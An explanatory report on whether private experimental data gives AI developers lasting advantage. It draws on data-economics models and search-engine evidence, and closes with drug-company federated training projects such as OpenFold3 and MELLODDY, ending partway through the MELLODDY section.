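# Private experimental data as a source of durable advantage among AI developers

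## What is private experimental data, and why might it decide who leads in AI?

Most of the data behind today's artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots is text that anyone can gather from the web. Some developers also hold records that nobody else has, because the records come from their own laboratories, vehicles, machines or products. For example, a drug company measures how tightly a candidate compound binds to a protein. A self-driving car logs the moment its safety driver takes the wheel, along with the sensor readings from the seconds before. A robot arm records its joint positions and motor currents when it fails to grasp a mug. A coding product records that a programmer rejected a change made by an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself over many steps).

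All four are records of what happened when someone or something tried an action in the world. Such records are private experimental data when one organisation holds them and its rivals cannot get them. Some researchers, founders and investors now expect leads in scientific AI and AI agents to depend more on such data than on computing power or algorithms. Others think such leads fade quickly.

### What counts as private experimental data

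Web text does not count as private experimental data, since every developer can collect it. Published papers come closer because they report experiments, but all rivals can read them at the same time, and they are an unrepresentative sample of what happens in the laboratory. Liam Fedus, who co-created ChatGPT at OpenAI and then co-founded Periodic Labs, a start-up that builds automated laboratories for materials research, described their defects in a podcast interview that the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). He said that two groups running the same experiment may get different results, and that a phrase like "we synthesised this material" can leave out a great many choices about how it was done. He added that failures are rarely published, which makes the literature heavily skewed as training material. Published figures for formation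 enthalpy, the heat that a compound takes in or gives off as it forms from its elements, vary so much that models trained on them predict poorly, according to Midha (2025) in *Investing in Periodic Labs*, a statement from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on why it invested in the company.

Passive observation falls outside the definition too, even when it is private. A year of footage from a roadside camera can show that drivers slow down outside a school, but not what would have happened if one of them had braked two seconds later. To find out what an action causes, somebody has to take it and record what happens, including unwanted results. In a talk that Physics World reported, David Silver, a computer scientist who led a research team at Google DeepMind, contrasted AI that ingests information like a student cramming for an exam with a baby that picks up toys, handles them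 and puts them down again.

Experimental records vary in how much they reveal. An instrument measures a molecule's binding strength directly. When a safety driver takes over from self-driving software, the record shows that the software's driving alarmed a person, but not whether a crash would have followed. A programmer's rejection of suggested code reflects taste as well as fact, since the code may have run perfectly. A large number of records partly makes up for this ambiguity. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a great deal of data about which suggestions users accept and reject.

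Private experimental data comes as an archive or as a stream. An archive is what an organisation has already collected, such as a drug company's past measurements. A stream keeps arriving because a laboratory, a fleet or a product is in operation. One company can have both: Recursion, a drug discovery firm in Salt Lake City, holds more than 50 petabytes of proprietary data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and its robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*

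The distinction between an archive and a stream of experimental data matters because their value changes differently over time. A rival can in principle reproduce an archive by repeating the work, and an archive loses value when nobody remembers why its owners ran the experiments. Fedus gives the example of a twenty-year-old set of physics simulations, which is almost useless by itself because the recipient knows neither what its makers were trying to do nor whether the result counted as a success. Periodic therefore tries to record the hypothesis, procedure and outcome together. 机器之心 reported that Periodic first had scientists wear cameras around the laboratory, which they disliked, and now uses voice notes and uploads from laboratory notebooks. The owner of a stream can fix gaps in the recorded context as they appear, though the stream costs money every day it runs.

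### Computing power, algorithms and data

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Making one takes computing power (chips and the electricity to run them), algorithms (the design of the model and the procedure that adjusts its parameters) and data. During training, a computer changes the parameters little by little until the model's outputs fit the data. Fine-tuning continues the training of an already capable model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, and is an obvious way to add private data to a general model. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

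Developers judge the result with a held-out test, which uses examples kept out of training, because a model can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. They plan with scaling laws, fitted formulas that describe how a model's error falls as data, model size or computing power grows. The value of a bigger dataset depends a lot on how steeply error falls as data grows.

Rivals can get some of these inputs more easily than others. They can buy or rent chips, though at great expense. Algorithms spread through papers and through staff who change jobs, as at Periodic, where Fedus came from OpenAI and his co-founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, from Google DeepMind. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, lets a newcomer use the results of somebody else's training run for free. A private record of a failed synthesis does not spread in any of these ways, so if everything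 else spreads, such records might be what still separates one developer from another. That inference is the core of the thesis, and it depends on the records being valuable as well as hard to get.

### The argument from experience

The best-known case for the value of such data is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a chapter for an MIT Press book. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. He and Silver argue that imitating people has made AI competent at many tasks, but that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system has already been used for training or soon will be. That data also lacks the theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs that nobody has made yet. Further progress therefore needs a source of data that improves as the system does. Data from an agent's own interactions with its environment meets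 this need, while a strong system soon outgrows any fixed method of generating synthetic data.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, using software that checks proofs.

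Silver and Sutton emphasize where the score comes from. If an expert scores a proposed experiment just by reading it, the system cannot learn any strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which are signals that the environment itself produces, such as an exam result, a heart rate or the measured strength of a material. People can also supply grounded rewards if they report consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake gives a better signal than someone who has only read the recipe. By that standard, a programmer who rejects code after running it supplies a stronger record than one who rejects it on sight.

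In their essay, Silver and Sutton illustrate why grounding matters by imagining a system that learned to reason from the human thought of an earlier age. Five thousand years ago it would have explained physics in terms of spirits, and three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by making predictions, running experiments and revising their principles, and Silver and Sutton expect AI to need to do the same.

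The essay doesn't address who would own the experience, which is a large gap on the question of leadership. AlphaProof's environment was a proof checker, which is software. A rival with enough computing power can set up its own checker and generate a hundred million proofs, so this kind of experience again comes down to computing power and algorithms. Mathematics has moved very fast on those terms. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, all from one unreleased model, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, also trains agents purely from an environment, with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia.

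Some questions can be settled only by physical experiment, not by software, such as whether an alloy cracks at high temperature or whether a new material superconducts when cooled with liquid nitrogen. Silver and Sutton point out that AI can learn from the physical world only as fast as actions and their consequences unfold there, which they say might slow runaway progress. This limit also affects competition, because a latecomer has to wait through the same experiments that the leader has already finished.

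### What the laboratory start-ups claim

Lila Sciences, a start-up building automated laboratories in Cambridge, Massachusetts, argues that leadership in AI for science will depend on owning the largest automated laboratory, not only on having the biggest data center (The Star, *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing*, 2025). In *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* (2026), Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, writes that the field has largely used up the internet's data. He says Lila has built a "proprietary scientific corpus" of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), compared with about 15 trillion for the entire internet.

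The comparison is less impressive than it looks because Beam's total combines measurements with "reasoning" tokens, which a model can generate by the trillion without any new experiments. Beam also doesn't claim that data replaces computing power. In the same statement, Beam calls for "extraordinary compute infrastructure" and thanks Nvidia for software that made Lila's reinforcement learning three times faster. Beam has also told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence and not by how many experiments a laboratory can run. That seems to weaken the case for owning a very large automated laboratory, unless its experiments are meant to train the intelligence.

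Periodic makes a similar argument from physics. In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, Cubuk says that theory and simulations "are not enough" for solid-state physics, and that building a laboratory inside a big software company had proved difficult. If other big companies face the same difficulty, it protects Periodic from richer rivals for a while. Midha describes laboratories whose data "exists nowhere else", where a model predicts a material's properties, robots make the material, and the score for reinforcement learning depends on whether the prediction was right. In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, fine-tuned on its own laboratory data to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, which researchers use to work out a crystal's structure.

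These statements come from companies that were raising money and an investor that had just supplied some. The companies and the investor also assume that automated laboratories produce reliable data, but such laboratories can produce errors as quickly as findings. The A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days without human help. Its researchers later had to correct the paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

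### The case that data advantages are shallow

Investors were debating whether data gives a company a lasting advantage well before the laboratory start-ups existed. *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* (Casado and Lauten, 2019) is an early and still useful statement of the case against. Casado and Lauten, who worked at Andreessen Horowitz, criticize the idea of a data feedback loop, in which a better product wins more use, more use yields more data, and the data improves the product. Founders liked to compare this loop to a telephone network, which becomes more useful to every subscriber as others join. Casado and Lauten reply that users of a product like Netflix do not connect to one another, and that the company simply has more data. Unlike new subscribers to a network, new data tends to become less valuable as it accumulates. Each new piece of unique data costs more to find, clean and label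 than the last, and it adds less because it overlaps with what the company already has.

Casado and Lauten illustrate this with a study of questions that customers put to a support chatbot. The first fifth of the effort covered about a fifth of the requests. Further gains took more work, and coverage levelled off at around 40 percent because so many customers ask questions that nobody else will ask. Data also goes out of date as streets and attitudes change, so a large collection needs constant updating to remain useful. Rivals can also create substitutes for the data they lack. Casado and Lauten describe a start-up with a handful of engineers that used synthetic data to beat two huge incumbents, whose decades of data did not suit the problem.

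This evidence consists of testimony from investors and one study of one kind of product, and customer questions are very different from experiments. The two investors also made exceptions for the pharmaceutical industry and credit bureaus such as Equifax, where they say proprietary data has supported dominance for decades. They think data protects its owner best when sources are few or unwilling to deal with more than one buyer. Their firm was therefore not quite contradicting them when it led Periodic's $300 million founding round six years later, since few sources of data are as scarce as measurements of materials that nobody else has made. It is harder to say whether those measurements will stay scarce once several companies run automated laboratories, and the 2019 essay gives reason to doubt it.

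### How to tell whether a lead is durable

Part of the disagreement comes from equating having data with having an advantage. Developers compete on capability, and a capability lead is a measurable gap between what one developer's system can do and what its rivals' systems can do. These gaps need careful measurement; Periodic reports that Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, but on a benchmark that Periodic built. A lead becomes a durable advantage only if rivals cannot close it soon at a cost they can bear.

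In any given case, then, the advantage depends on how long a rival would need to match the capability, what that would cost, and what substitute the rival could use for the private data. The substitute could be a simulator, data bought from a third party, a better algorithm, or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of the leader's model. These three factors affect one another. A good simulator can turn a ten-year wait into a few months of computing, but if a rival has to work with living cells or real roads, doubling its budget may cut the time by much less than half.

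The test gives different first guesses for the four records at the start. Any contract laboratory can measure one binding strength within weeks, so a drug company has an advantage only if it holds hundreds of thousands of these measurements and a rival's model needs that many. To collect takeovers by safety drivers, a rival needs cars, drivers and miles, unless simulated traffic is a good enough substitute. Each failed grasp costs little to collect, but a rival has to own robots to collect them. Every company with a popular coding tool accumulates rejected code changes, so these records may protect the few large companies from newcomers but do very little to protect them from each other.

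## When does having more data give a lead that rivals cannot close?

Any number of firms can use the same data at the same time. Two drug companies can both train a model on the same table of measurements without degrading it, whereas they cannot both run the same robot at the same hour. Economists call such goods non-rival. Published ideas are also non-rival, but the owner of a dataset can keep it on a private server, and usually wants to.

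Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, build a mathematical model of an economy in which firms collect, use and trade data. If firms lost nothing by selling copies of their data, every firm would sell all its data to every other firm, which does not happen. The model therefore assumes that a seller loses a fraction of the data it sells. That fraction represents the market power a firm gives up when its rivals know what it knows, as well as privacy rules and the cost of trading.

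Secrecy stops rivals from copying a developer's data but not from collecting similar data. A data lead therefore lasts only if more data would still improve the product substantially and rivals cannot catch up on collection. Simple arithmetic shows that these conditions are hard to meet.

### How much more data helps

In many machine learning tasks, the error on a held-out test falls roughly along this curve:

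error = a × D^(−b)

D is the amount of training data, a is a constant that sets the scale, and b measures how steeply the error falls as D grows. This is the simplest kind of scaling law, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has fitted such curves to driving data. If two firms use the same method, a is the same for both, so the gap between them depends only on b and the ratio of their dataset sizes.

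Suppose error is proportional to n^(−b), where n is the amount of data, and the leader has ten times as much data as its rival. The leader's error is then about 37 percent lower than the rival's if b = 0.2, but only 11 percent lower if b = 0.05. To halve its error, a firm must multiply its data by 2^(1/b), which is 32 if b = 0.2 and about a million if b = 0.05. At a constant cost per record, a firm whose dataset cost $1 million would need one costing $32 million in the first case and about $1 trillion in the second.

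Many tasks also have a floor below which error cannot fall. Two laboratories that measure the same binding strength get slightly different answers, and no amount of training data lets a model predict that noise. With a floor c, the formula becomes error = c + a × D^(−b). As both firms collect more data, their errors approach c and the gap between them closes.

Whether a gap in error matters depends on the use. If chemists will rely on a model only above a certain accuracy, an 11 percent difference in error might determine whether a product sells. If both models are well past that accuracy, buyers may not notice the difference.

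### Why a head start fades

If the leader starts with 10 million records and the rival with none, and each then collects 1 million a month, the leader will always be 10 million records ahead. But the ratio of their totals will approach one, and that ratio determines the gap in error.

| Months of collecting | Leader's records | Rival's records | Leader's error is lower by (b = 0.2) | Leader's error is lower by (b = 0.05) |
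|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 million | 1 million | 38% | 11% |
| 10 | 20 million | 10 million | 13% | 3% |
| 50 | 60 million | 50 million | 4% | 1% |
| 100 | 110 million | 100 million | 2% | 0.5% |

The leader can keep its advantage by collecting data faster than its rivals. If it always gathers twice as many records a month as a rival, the ratio of their totals approaches two, and on the steeper curve the leader's error stays about 13 percent lower. But if it collects faster only because it spends more, a rich rival can match its budget.

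Founders who talk about a data feedback loop mean that the leader collects data faster because its product is better. The learning curve makes this lead hard to keep. To keep a ten-to-one lead in data, the leader must collect ten times as much each month as its rival. With b = 0.2, its error is only 37 percent lower, and that difference has to attract ten times the use. More generally, each 1 percent fall in error has to bring about 5 percent more use when b = 0.2, and about 20 percent more when b = 0.05. If users respond less strongly, the ratio still drifts towards one, but more slowly.

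The table also assumes that a record gathered today is as good as an old one, which is not always true. Nobody can repeat the measurements that doctors took from patients during an epidemic that has ended. A rival without those records cannot collect them later, so if the model needs them, the head start is permanent.

### When the better product wins the customers

Real firms can also cut prices to win users and their data. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that have the same unit costs and compete on price over infinitely many periods. Customers are all alike, so one firm wins all of them in each period. Each product's value has a fixed part, which needs no data, and a part that grows with the number of customers the firm has already served, up to a limit. Customers know exactly how good each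 product is. Both firms look ahead and will sell at a loss today if today's customers make the product valuable enough later.

In this model, the entrant wins and keeps winning if the fixed part of its product is better than the incumbent's by at least a cutoff. The cutoff is the average value the incumbent would get from learning over all future periods, with later periods counting for less, minus the same average for the entrant.

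Suppose learning adds one unit of value per period for ten periods, and the incumbent has finished learning while the entrant has not started. Data then makes the incumbent's product ten units better on the first day. If a dollar next period is worth 90 cents to both firms today, the entrant needs an algorithm only about 4.1 units better to displace the incumbent. If it is worth 99 cents, the entrant needs an algorithm about 0.5 units better. An entrant with a slightly better algorithm and patient investors can therefore displace a firm with a big head start, though it has to sell an inferior product at a loss while it learns. If the same ten units took fifty periods to learn, and a dollar next period were again worth 90 cents, the entrant would need an algorithm about 8.2 units better. So in this model, the time a rival needs to learn matters about as much as the size of the gap.

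An entrant with less data and an equally good basic product can also win if it can eventually get more value from each customer's data than the incumbent can.

Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users from learning about one user. Google Maps learns across users, because every driver's phone improves the traffic predictions that all drivers see. Google's Nest thermostat learns the habits of one household, which makes that household reluctant to switch but doesn't improve the product for its neighbours. The condition for winning is the same in both cases, but the winner earns more from learning across users. When a firm learns about each customer separately, the customer gains from having a strong alternative supplier and takes this into account when buying, so the winner has to charge less.

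The two kinds of learning together can produce a network effect. Once a search engine has adapted to someone's habits, switching means giving up the better results, even if every engine is free. It therefore makes sense to choose the engine that other people are likely to choose, since it will improve most. Expectations about what others will choose can then keep customers with a firm that would otherwise lose to a rival. However, in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the economics consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and lock customers in less.

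The model's assumptions favor entrants in two ways, since an entrant can fund any losses that eventually pay off and customers never misjudge a product. But the model also assumes that every customer switches to the better offer at once, which makes the feedback loop as strong as possible.

### Slow starts, diminishing returns and stale data

Farboodi and Veldkamp model many firms, each too small to affect prices. Each firm chooses how to make its product, and the further its choice is from the best method, the worse the product. The best method keeps drifting, and every sale produces data that helps the firm forecast what it will be next. Farboodi and Veldkamp define a firm's stock of knowledge as the precision of this forecast, which is one divided by its expected squared error.

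Data can bring increasing returns at first. A firm with little data makes a poor product, sells little and so collects little. As its data grows, quality improves, which raises output and brings in more data. A newcomer among established firms can therefore grow along an S-shaped path, slowly at first, then faster, before levelling off. It may have to lose money at the beginning, which Farboodi and Veldkamp compare to Amazon's loss of $2.8 billion before it made a profit. The newcomer can shorten the slow phase by buying data. Under some conditions, such as when there is a great deal to learn, returns diminish from the start and the slow phase does not occur.

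In the long run, returns to data diminish, because forecast error cannot fall below zero and some of the future is random. Farboodi and Veldkamp fit the model to the US economy and estimate that infinite data would have raised output by almost 30 percent in 2003 but by only 12 percent in 2018, because firms already had much more data by then.

Old data also loses value as the world changes. If a firm with a stock of knowledge Ω learns nothing new for one period, the share it loses is

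1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

where ρ measures how much of the current state carries over to the next period and σ² is the variance of the random changes. Farboodi and Veldkamp use ρ = 0.98 and σ² = 0.0026 for the US economy. With these values, a firm with a stock of 100 loses about 18 percent in a period, and a firm with a stock of 1,000 loses about 72 percent. A ten-to-one lead shrinks to about 3.4 to one in a single period without new data. The better informed firm loses more because it knew today's state almost exactly, and most of its uncertainty about tomorrow comes from changes that have not happened yet.

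A protein's binding strength does not change over time, so ρ is 1, σ² is 0 and the loss is zero. A drug company's measurements can therefore stay accurate for decades. However, Liam Fedus of Periodic Labs points out that people forget what old experiments were for.

The returns to data need not diminish when firms use it for research and development, because each discovery can permanently improve their products. Accumulating data can then keep an economy growing. This result is about whole economies and does not show that any one firm stays ahead. Still, it suggests that a laboratory might keep a lead through its discoveries, such as a patented material, after losing its lead in data.

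### When the customer does the learning

Companies that build products on other companies' AI models learn from experience too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects competition between the model developers. In its two-period model, an incumbent developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information, how many tools and what rights it gives customers to adapt its model. A customer, such as the maker of a coding product, adapts the model and serves users with it. A rival developer offers a competing model in the second period.

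As people use the product, the customer gets better at adapting the incumbent's model, learning where it fails and how best to prompt and test it. A customer that switched would have to learn much of this again. Published tools and settings can partly offset this lock-in, since they can also make the rival's model easier to adopt.

The incumbent's best strategy depends on how strong the learning is. If it is weak, keeping the customer costs too much, so the incumbent follows what Xu and colleagues call Harvest: it is fully open, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. With stronger learning, the incumbent switches to Defend, keeping the high fee but restricting openness to make leaving harder. When learning is very strong, it chooses Dominate, which combines a low fee with more openness, because heavy early use builds enough experience to keep the customer anyway. Keeping the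 customer is harder if the customer can take its experience to another model.

The quality of the incumbent's model never changes in this analysis. The incumbent can keep its customer without any capability lead, so Xu and colleagues describe lock-in rather than a durable advantage in the strict sense. The customer also keeps what is learned and may use several suppliers' models, as Cursor does. To gain a capability lead, the developer would have to obtain the usage records and train on them.

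### Evidence from Amazon and web search

These models do not specify how steep the curves are in practice. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) uses Amazon's retail data to measure how the accuracy of sales forecasts changes with the number of products and with how long each product has been on sale. In theory, error should shrink with the square root of each (b = 0.5). Forecasts did improve as products stayed on sale longer, but adding more products made essentially no difference.

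Amazon's enormous product range, which a small shop could never match, did little to improve its forecasts. A longer history of the same product did help, but a competitor that starts selling that product today can build up a history at the same speed. This lead is the head start that fades in the table above.

Web search is the best-known example of a supposed data feedback loop. Google has about 90 percent of the world market, and its rivals have long argued that its store of past searches and clicks keeps them out. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested parts of this claim in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, using an experiment on 2,354 US desktop internet users and internal records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

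To estimate the value of data, Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 search terms for a year, all of them terms that Bing had no record of from the previous year. They measured how often people clicked on results as Bing saw more searches for the same term. People who search for a news story early may be keener to click than people who search later, so the researchers counted only the changes in clicking that came from changes in the top result. Each doubling of searches raised the click rate by roughly half a percentage point. They compare this with two earlier studies. One, by He and colleagues, found a gain of about 2 points as searches for a term rose from 300 to 1,900, where the new estimate implies 1.5. The other, by Schaefer and Sapi, found a gain of 3 to 5 points between one search and 5,000, where the new estimate implies 6.1.

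Google's data would give Bing about nine times as many searches to learn from. Allcott and colleagues estimate that this would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. If every search without a click counted as an error, errors would fall by less than 2 percent, compared with about 10 percent on the curve with b = 0.05. This comparison is crude because many people find their answer on the results page without clicking.

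The link from quality back to use was weak as well. The researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants who had been paid to try it. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and the estimate was so noisy that the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. Paying people to try Bing had a larger effect. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2 percent picked Bing. When they offered users $10 to switch for two weeks, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those stayed with Bing afterwards when free to choose. In simulations, removing inertia and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent, while giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's share at 88.9 percent. The second result is relevant to the data sharing that a US court has ordered.

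Allcott and colleagues call their estimates of the value of data more speculative than the rest of their findings. The estimates rest only on new search terms, and the researchers had to extrapolate to popular ones. Some of the team had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in litigation.

*How Important are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* describes an experiment on a search engine much smaller than Google and gives data a larger role. The researchers kept the engine's algorithm fixed and changed only how much data it could use. For some kinds of search, its results were about as good as Google's. The overall gap in quality came from rare searches, which made up 74 percent of the traffic in the data. More data on these searches improved the results.

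The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Bing is only about three doublings behind Google. An engine with a thousandth of Google's searches would be ten doublings behind, or roughly five points of click rate by Allcott and colleagues' estimate. Data may therefore keep very small firms out but give large firms little lead over each other. The study of the small engine also concludes that sharing data is necessary but not sufficient for more competition, which agrees with the finding that Bing would gain few users from Google's data alone.

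### How far this applies to AI models

Rare cases are probably important here too. Common requests soon produce more examples than a model needs, while unusual road situations and odd chemical reactions stay scarce even in very large datasets. A leader and a rival may do equally well on common cases but differ a lot on rare ones, and an overall error rate can hide that difference. If the rare cases decide whether a product is safe or useful, the error rate on those cases matters most, and more data may still reduce it quickly after the overall rate has levelled off.

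People use a search engine for free, rarely compare it with another and often forget that they could switch, so their weak response to quality is a less useful guide to how drug companies choose models. A drug company that pays for a model can test it against its own experiments before buying, and will probably respond more to quality. Improving a model would therefore increase its use more than improving a search engine does.

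Laboratory data also differs from search clicks because somebody has to pay for each experiment, whereas searches and sales produce data as a by-product. A laboratory start-up with a better model will not automatically get more measurements. It has to make money from the model and spend it on experiments, and a rival can skip the first step if investors are willing to pay. But a laboratory can choose the experiments that its model would learn most from, which neither Bing nor Amazon could do with its customers. Well-chosen experiments might make error fall faster than the curve for randomly collected data implies.

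AI rivals also seldom start from nothing, because they can fine-tune an open-weight model on a modest private dataset. This helps more when the model's public training data closely resembles the private task. It should therefore help more with writing code, for which public examples are plentiful, than with materials that nobody has made.

### Five conditions for a durable lead

A lead from private data should last longest if five conditions all hold. First, more data must still reduce error substantially at the amounts the leader and its rivals have. Rivals rarely need to match the leader. With b = 0.2, a rival that can accept an error 10 percent higher than the leader's needs about 62 percent of the leader's data. With b = 0.05, it needs only about 15 percent.

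The data must also be hard to gather again, and a delay that money can't shorten protects a lead better than a high price does. A well-funded rival can hire ten contract laboratories, but it still has to wait five years for the results of a five-year patient trial. Data from rare events or from conditions that no longer exist is even better protected.

A lead from data lasts only if rivals have no good substitute for the data. If the substitute is a better algorithm, the learning curve gives a rough idea of how much better it has to be. Suppose error falls in proportion to n^−b, where n is the amount of data. When b = 0.05, an algorithm that cuts error by 11 percent matches the gain from ten times as much data. When b = 0.2, it has to cut error by 37 percent.

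A lead from data lasts only if little of the data leaks out. Because data is non-rival, a single copy gives the recipient everything the owner had, and the owner may not notice the leak. A product can also reveal some of what its developer learned from the data. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a small search company that had built its search suggestions using the market leader's autocomplete service. The small company did not need the leader's records of past searches, because the suggestions already reflected them.

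Finally, the task should need fresh data. This makes an archive less valuable but helps a developer that keeps collecting data, because anything rivals buy, steal or copy from the product soon goes out of date. When the task never changes, as with binding strengths, an archive can support a lead for many years without new measurements, as long as the other four conditions hold. But if a copy leaks, the owner has no newer data to fall back on.

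## How much do drug companies' private archives improve AI models?

Drug discovery is one of the fields where a private archive is most likely to give an AI developer a lasting lead, because old binding measurements stay accurate and rivals cannot download them. Two collaborations have measured how much these archives help by having competing companies train one model together. MELLODDY, which ten companies ran from 2019 to 2022 with European funding, produced small gains. The Federated OpenFold3 Initiative, a five-company project whose results Nature reported in September 2026, produced much larger gains.

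### What the archives hold

Almost every modern drug works by attaching to a protein in the body. Chemists call the attaching molecule a ligand and the position it takes up its pose. Drug companies keep structures, three-dimensional maps of a protein's atoms, often with a ligand in place. They also keep measurements of how tightly ligands bind and the results of screening, in which machines quickly test huge numbers of compounds, most of which do nothing.

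Structures are scarcer than binding measurements because researchers usually have to grow a crystal of the protein and work out the positions of its atoms from how it scatters X-rays. Apheris, a Berlin company, sells software that lets competitors train a model together without showing each other their data. According to Apheris' *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*, its customers' networks connect more than 100 million binding measurements but just over 20,000 structures.

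The main public archive, the Protein Data Bank, has over 240,000 structures. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, which describes the consortium of nine drug companies that Apheris organises, counts only about 10,600 that include an approved or experimental drug. Google DeepMind's 2024 model, AlphaFold 3, could not train on about 3,000 of those because they were too recent. By a different count, in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, only about 2 percent of the public structures used for training are paired with drug-like molecules.

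Drug companies seldom publish their protein structures because these show which protein a company is pursuing and what its chemists have tried. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* quotes John Karanicolas, head of computational drug discovery at AbbVie, who told Nature that the companies' internal data is exactly what the public archive lacks.

### Why models struggle with unfamiliar molecules

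AlphaFold 3 and its successors are co-folding models, which use a protein's sequence and a ligand's chemical structure to predict the shape the two form together. On the public benchmark PoseBusters, AlphaFold 3 places more than 75 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position, and several later models do about as well. Two ångströms is slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms, so these predictions are close enough for many purposes.

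That score falls when the structure to be predicted is less like those in the training data. A benchmark called Runs N' Poses contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures from the Protein Data Bank and a measure of how closely each one resembles the training data. A training structure counts as similar if it has a similar ligand pose in a similar protein pocket. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to study seven models and found that accuracy depends strongly on this similarity.

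To test for the same weakness, a team at the University of Basel made physically motivated changes to protein–ligand complexes. The models' predictions hardly changed, even when the team altered key parts of the structure. 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese account of the OpenFold3 project and its background, takes this as a sign that the models largely memorise their training examples without learning the underlying physics and chemistry.

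Public models can still predict how some new molecules bind, though. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested three of them on 557 new structures of a single protein, none of which the models had trained on. The models could find the right ligand pose even when they got the protein's shape wrong.

If a model's accuracy depends on training on similar examples, a company that has spent decades on unusual molecules holds the data that public models need most. But each company has only a few thousand structures and will not share them with competitors.

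### How competitors train one model together

Federated training gets around this by moving the model to the data. A central server sends an identical copy of the model to every company. Each company trains its copy on its own data for a short while, inside its own computer systems, and returns the changed parameters. The server then averages the returned copies and sends out the result as the next starting point, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving. With five companies, the averaging step is

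w = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + p₄w₄ + p₅w₅

where w₁ to w₅ are the companies' parameters and the weights p₁ to p₅ add up to one. Suppose two companies with equal weights start from a parameter value of 0.50. If one company's data pushes it up to 0.56 and the other's pushes it down to 0.48, both continue from 0.52. Neither has seen the other's molecules, but both sets of molecules have affected the model.

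The OpenFold3 project followed this recipe with an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3 that Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University built. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the run. Each of the five companies used 16 Nvidia H100 chips, 80 in all, for close to a month. Each company adjusted its copy of the model after computing the errors on eight batches of examples, and the server averaged the five copies after every ten adjustments. Averaging more often would have taken too long, because each company's update was about 2 gigabytes and had to travel over a slow, restricted connection.

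The server also had to wait for the slowest company. A delay of 24 seconds per round adds up to 40 minutes over 100 rounds, so the engineers spent much of their effort finding small delays. During preparation they also found a memory leak in open-source software that could have stopped the run.

According to 网易, preparing the data was the hardest part. The companies had stored their structures in different formats, with different naming rules and annotations, and nobody could inspect all the files in one place. They agreed on a common format and on quality thresholds, and each company then converted and checked its own files. When one company found a problem with an unusual case, the others could use the same fix.

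Federated training averages copies of a model that are trained separately. Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* reports from tests with OpenFold3 and another model that this can match training on all the data in one place if the setup is right, even though the copies drift apart between rounds.

A trained model can reveal some of its training data, so the OpenFold3 team tried to reconstruct private structures from its own model and to determine whether a given compound had been in the training set. The team found no leak that an attacker could use. An attacker would already need a compound's full three-dimensional structure to confirm that it was in the training set, and so would learn little by confirming it.

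### MELLODDY's small gains

MELLODDY applied federated training to a different kind of record, the results of assays (laboratory tests of what a compound does). Its ten members, which included Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, brought more than 2.6 billion data points from over 21 million molecules and more than 40,000 assays. Their model was a fairly simple neural network that predicted assay results from each molecule's fingerprint, a list of the small chemical fragments it contains. After each round of training, the platform combined the companies' contributions cryptographically, which kept each one hidden.

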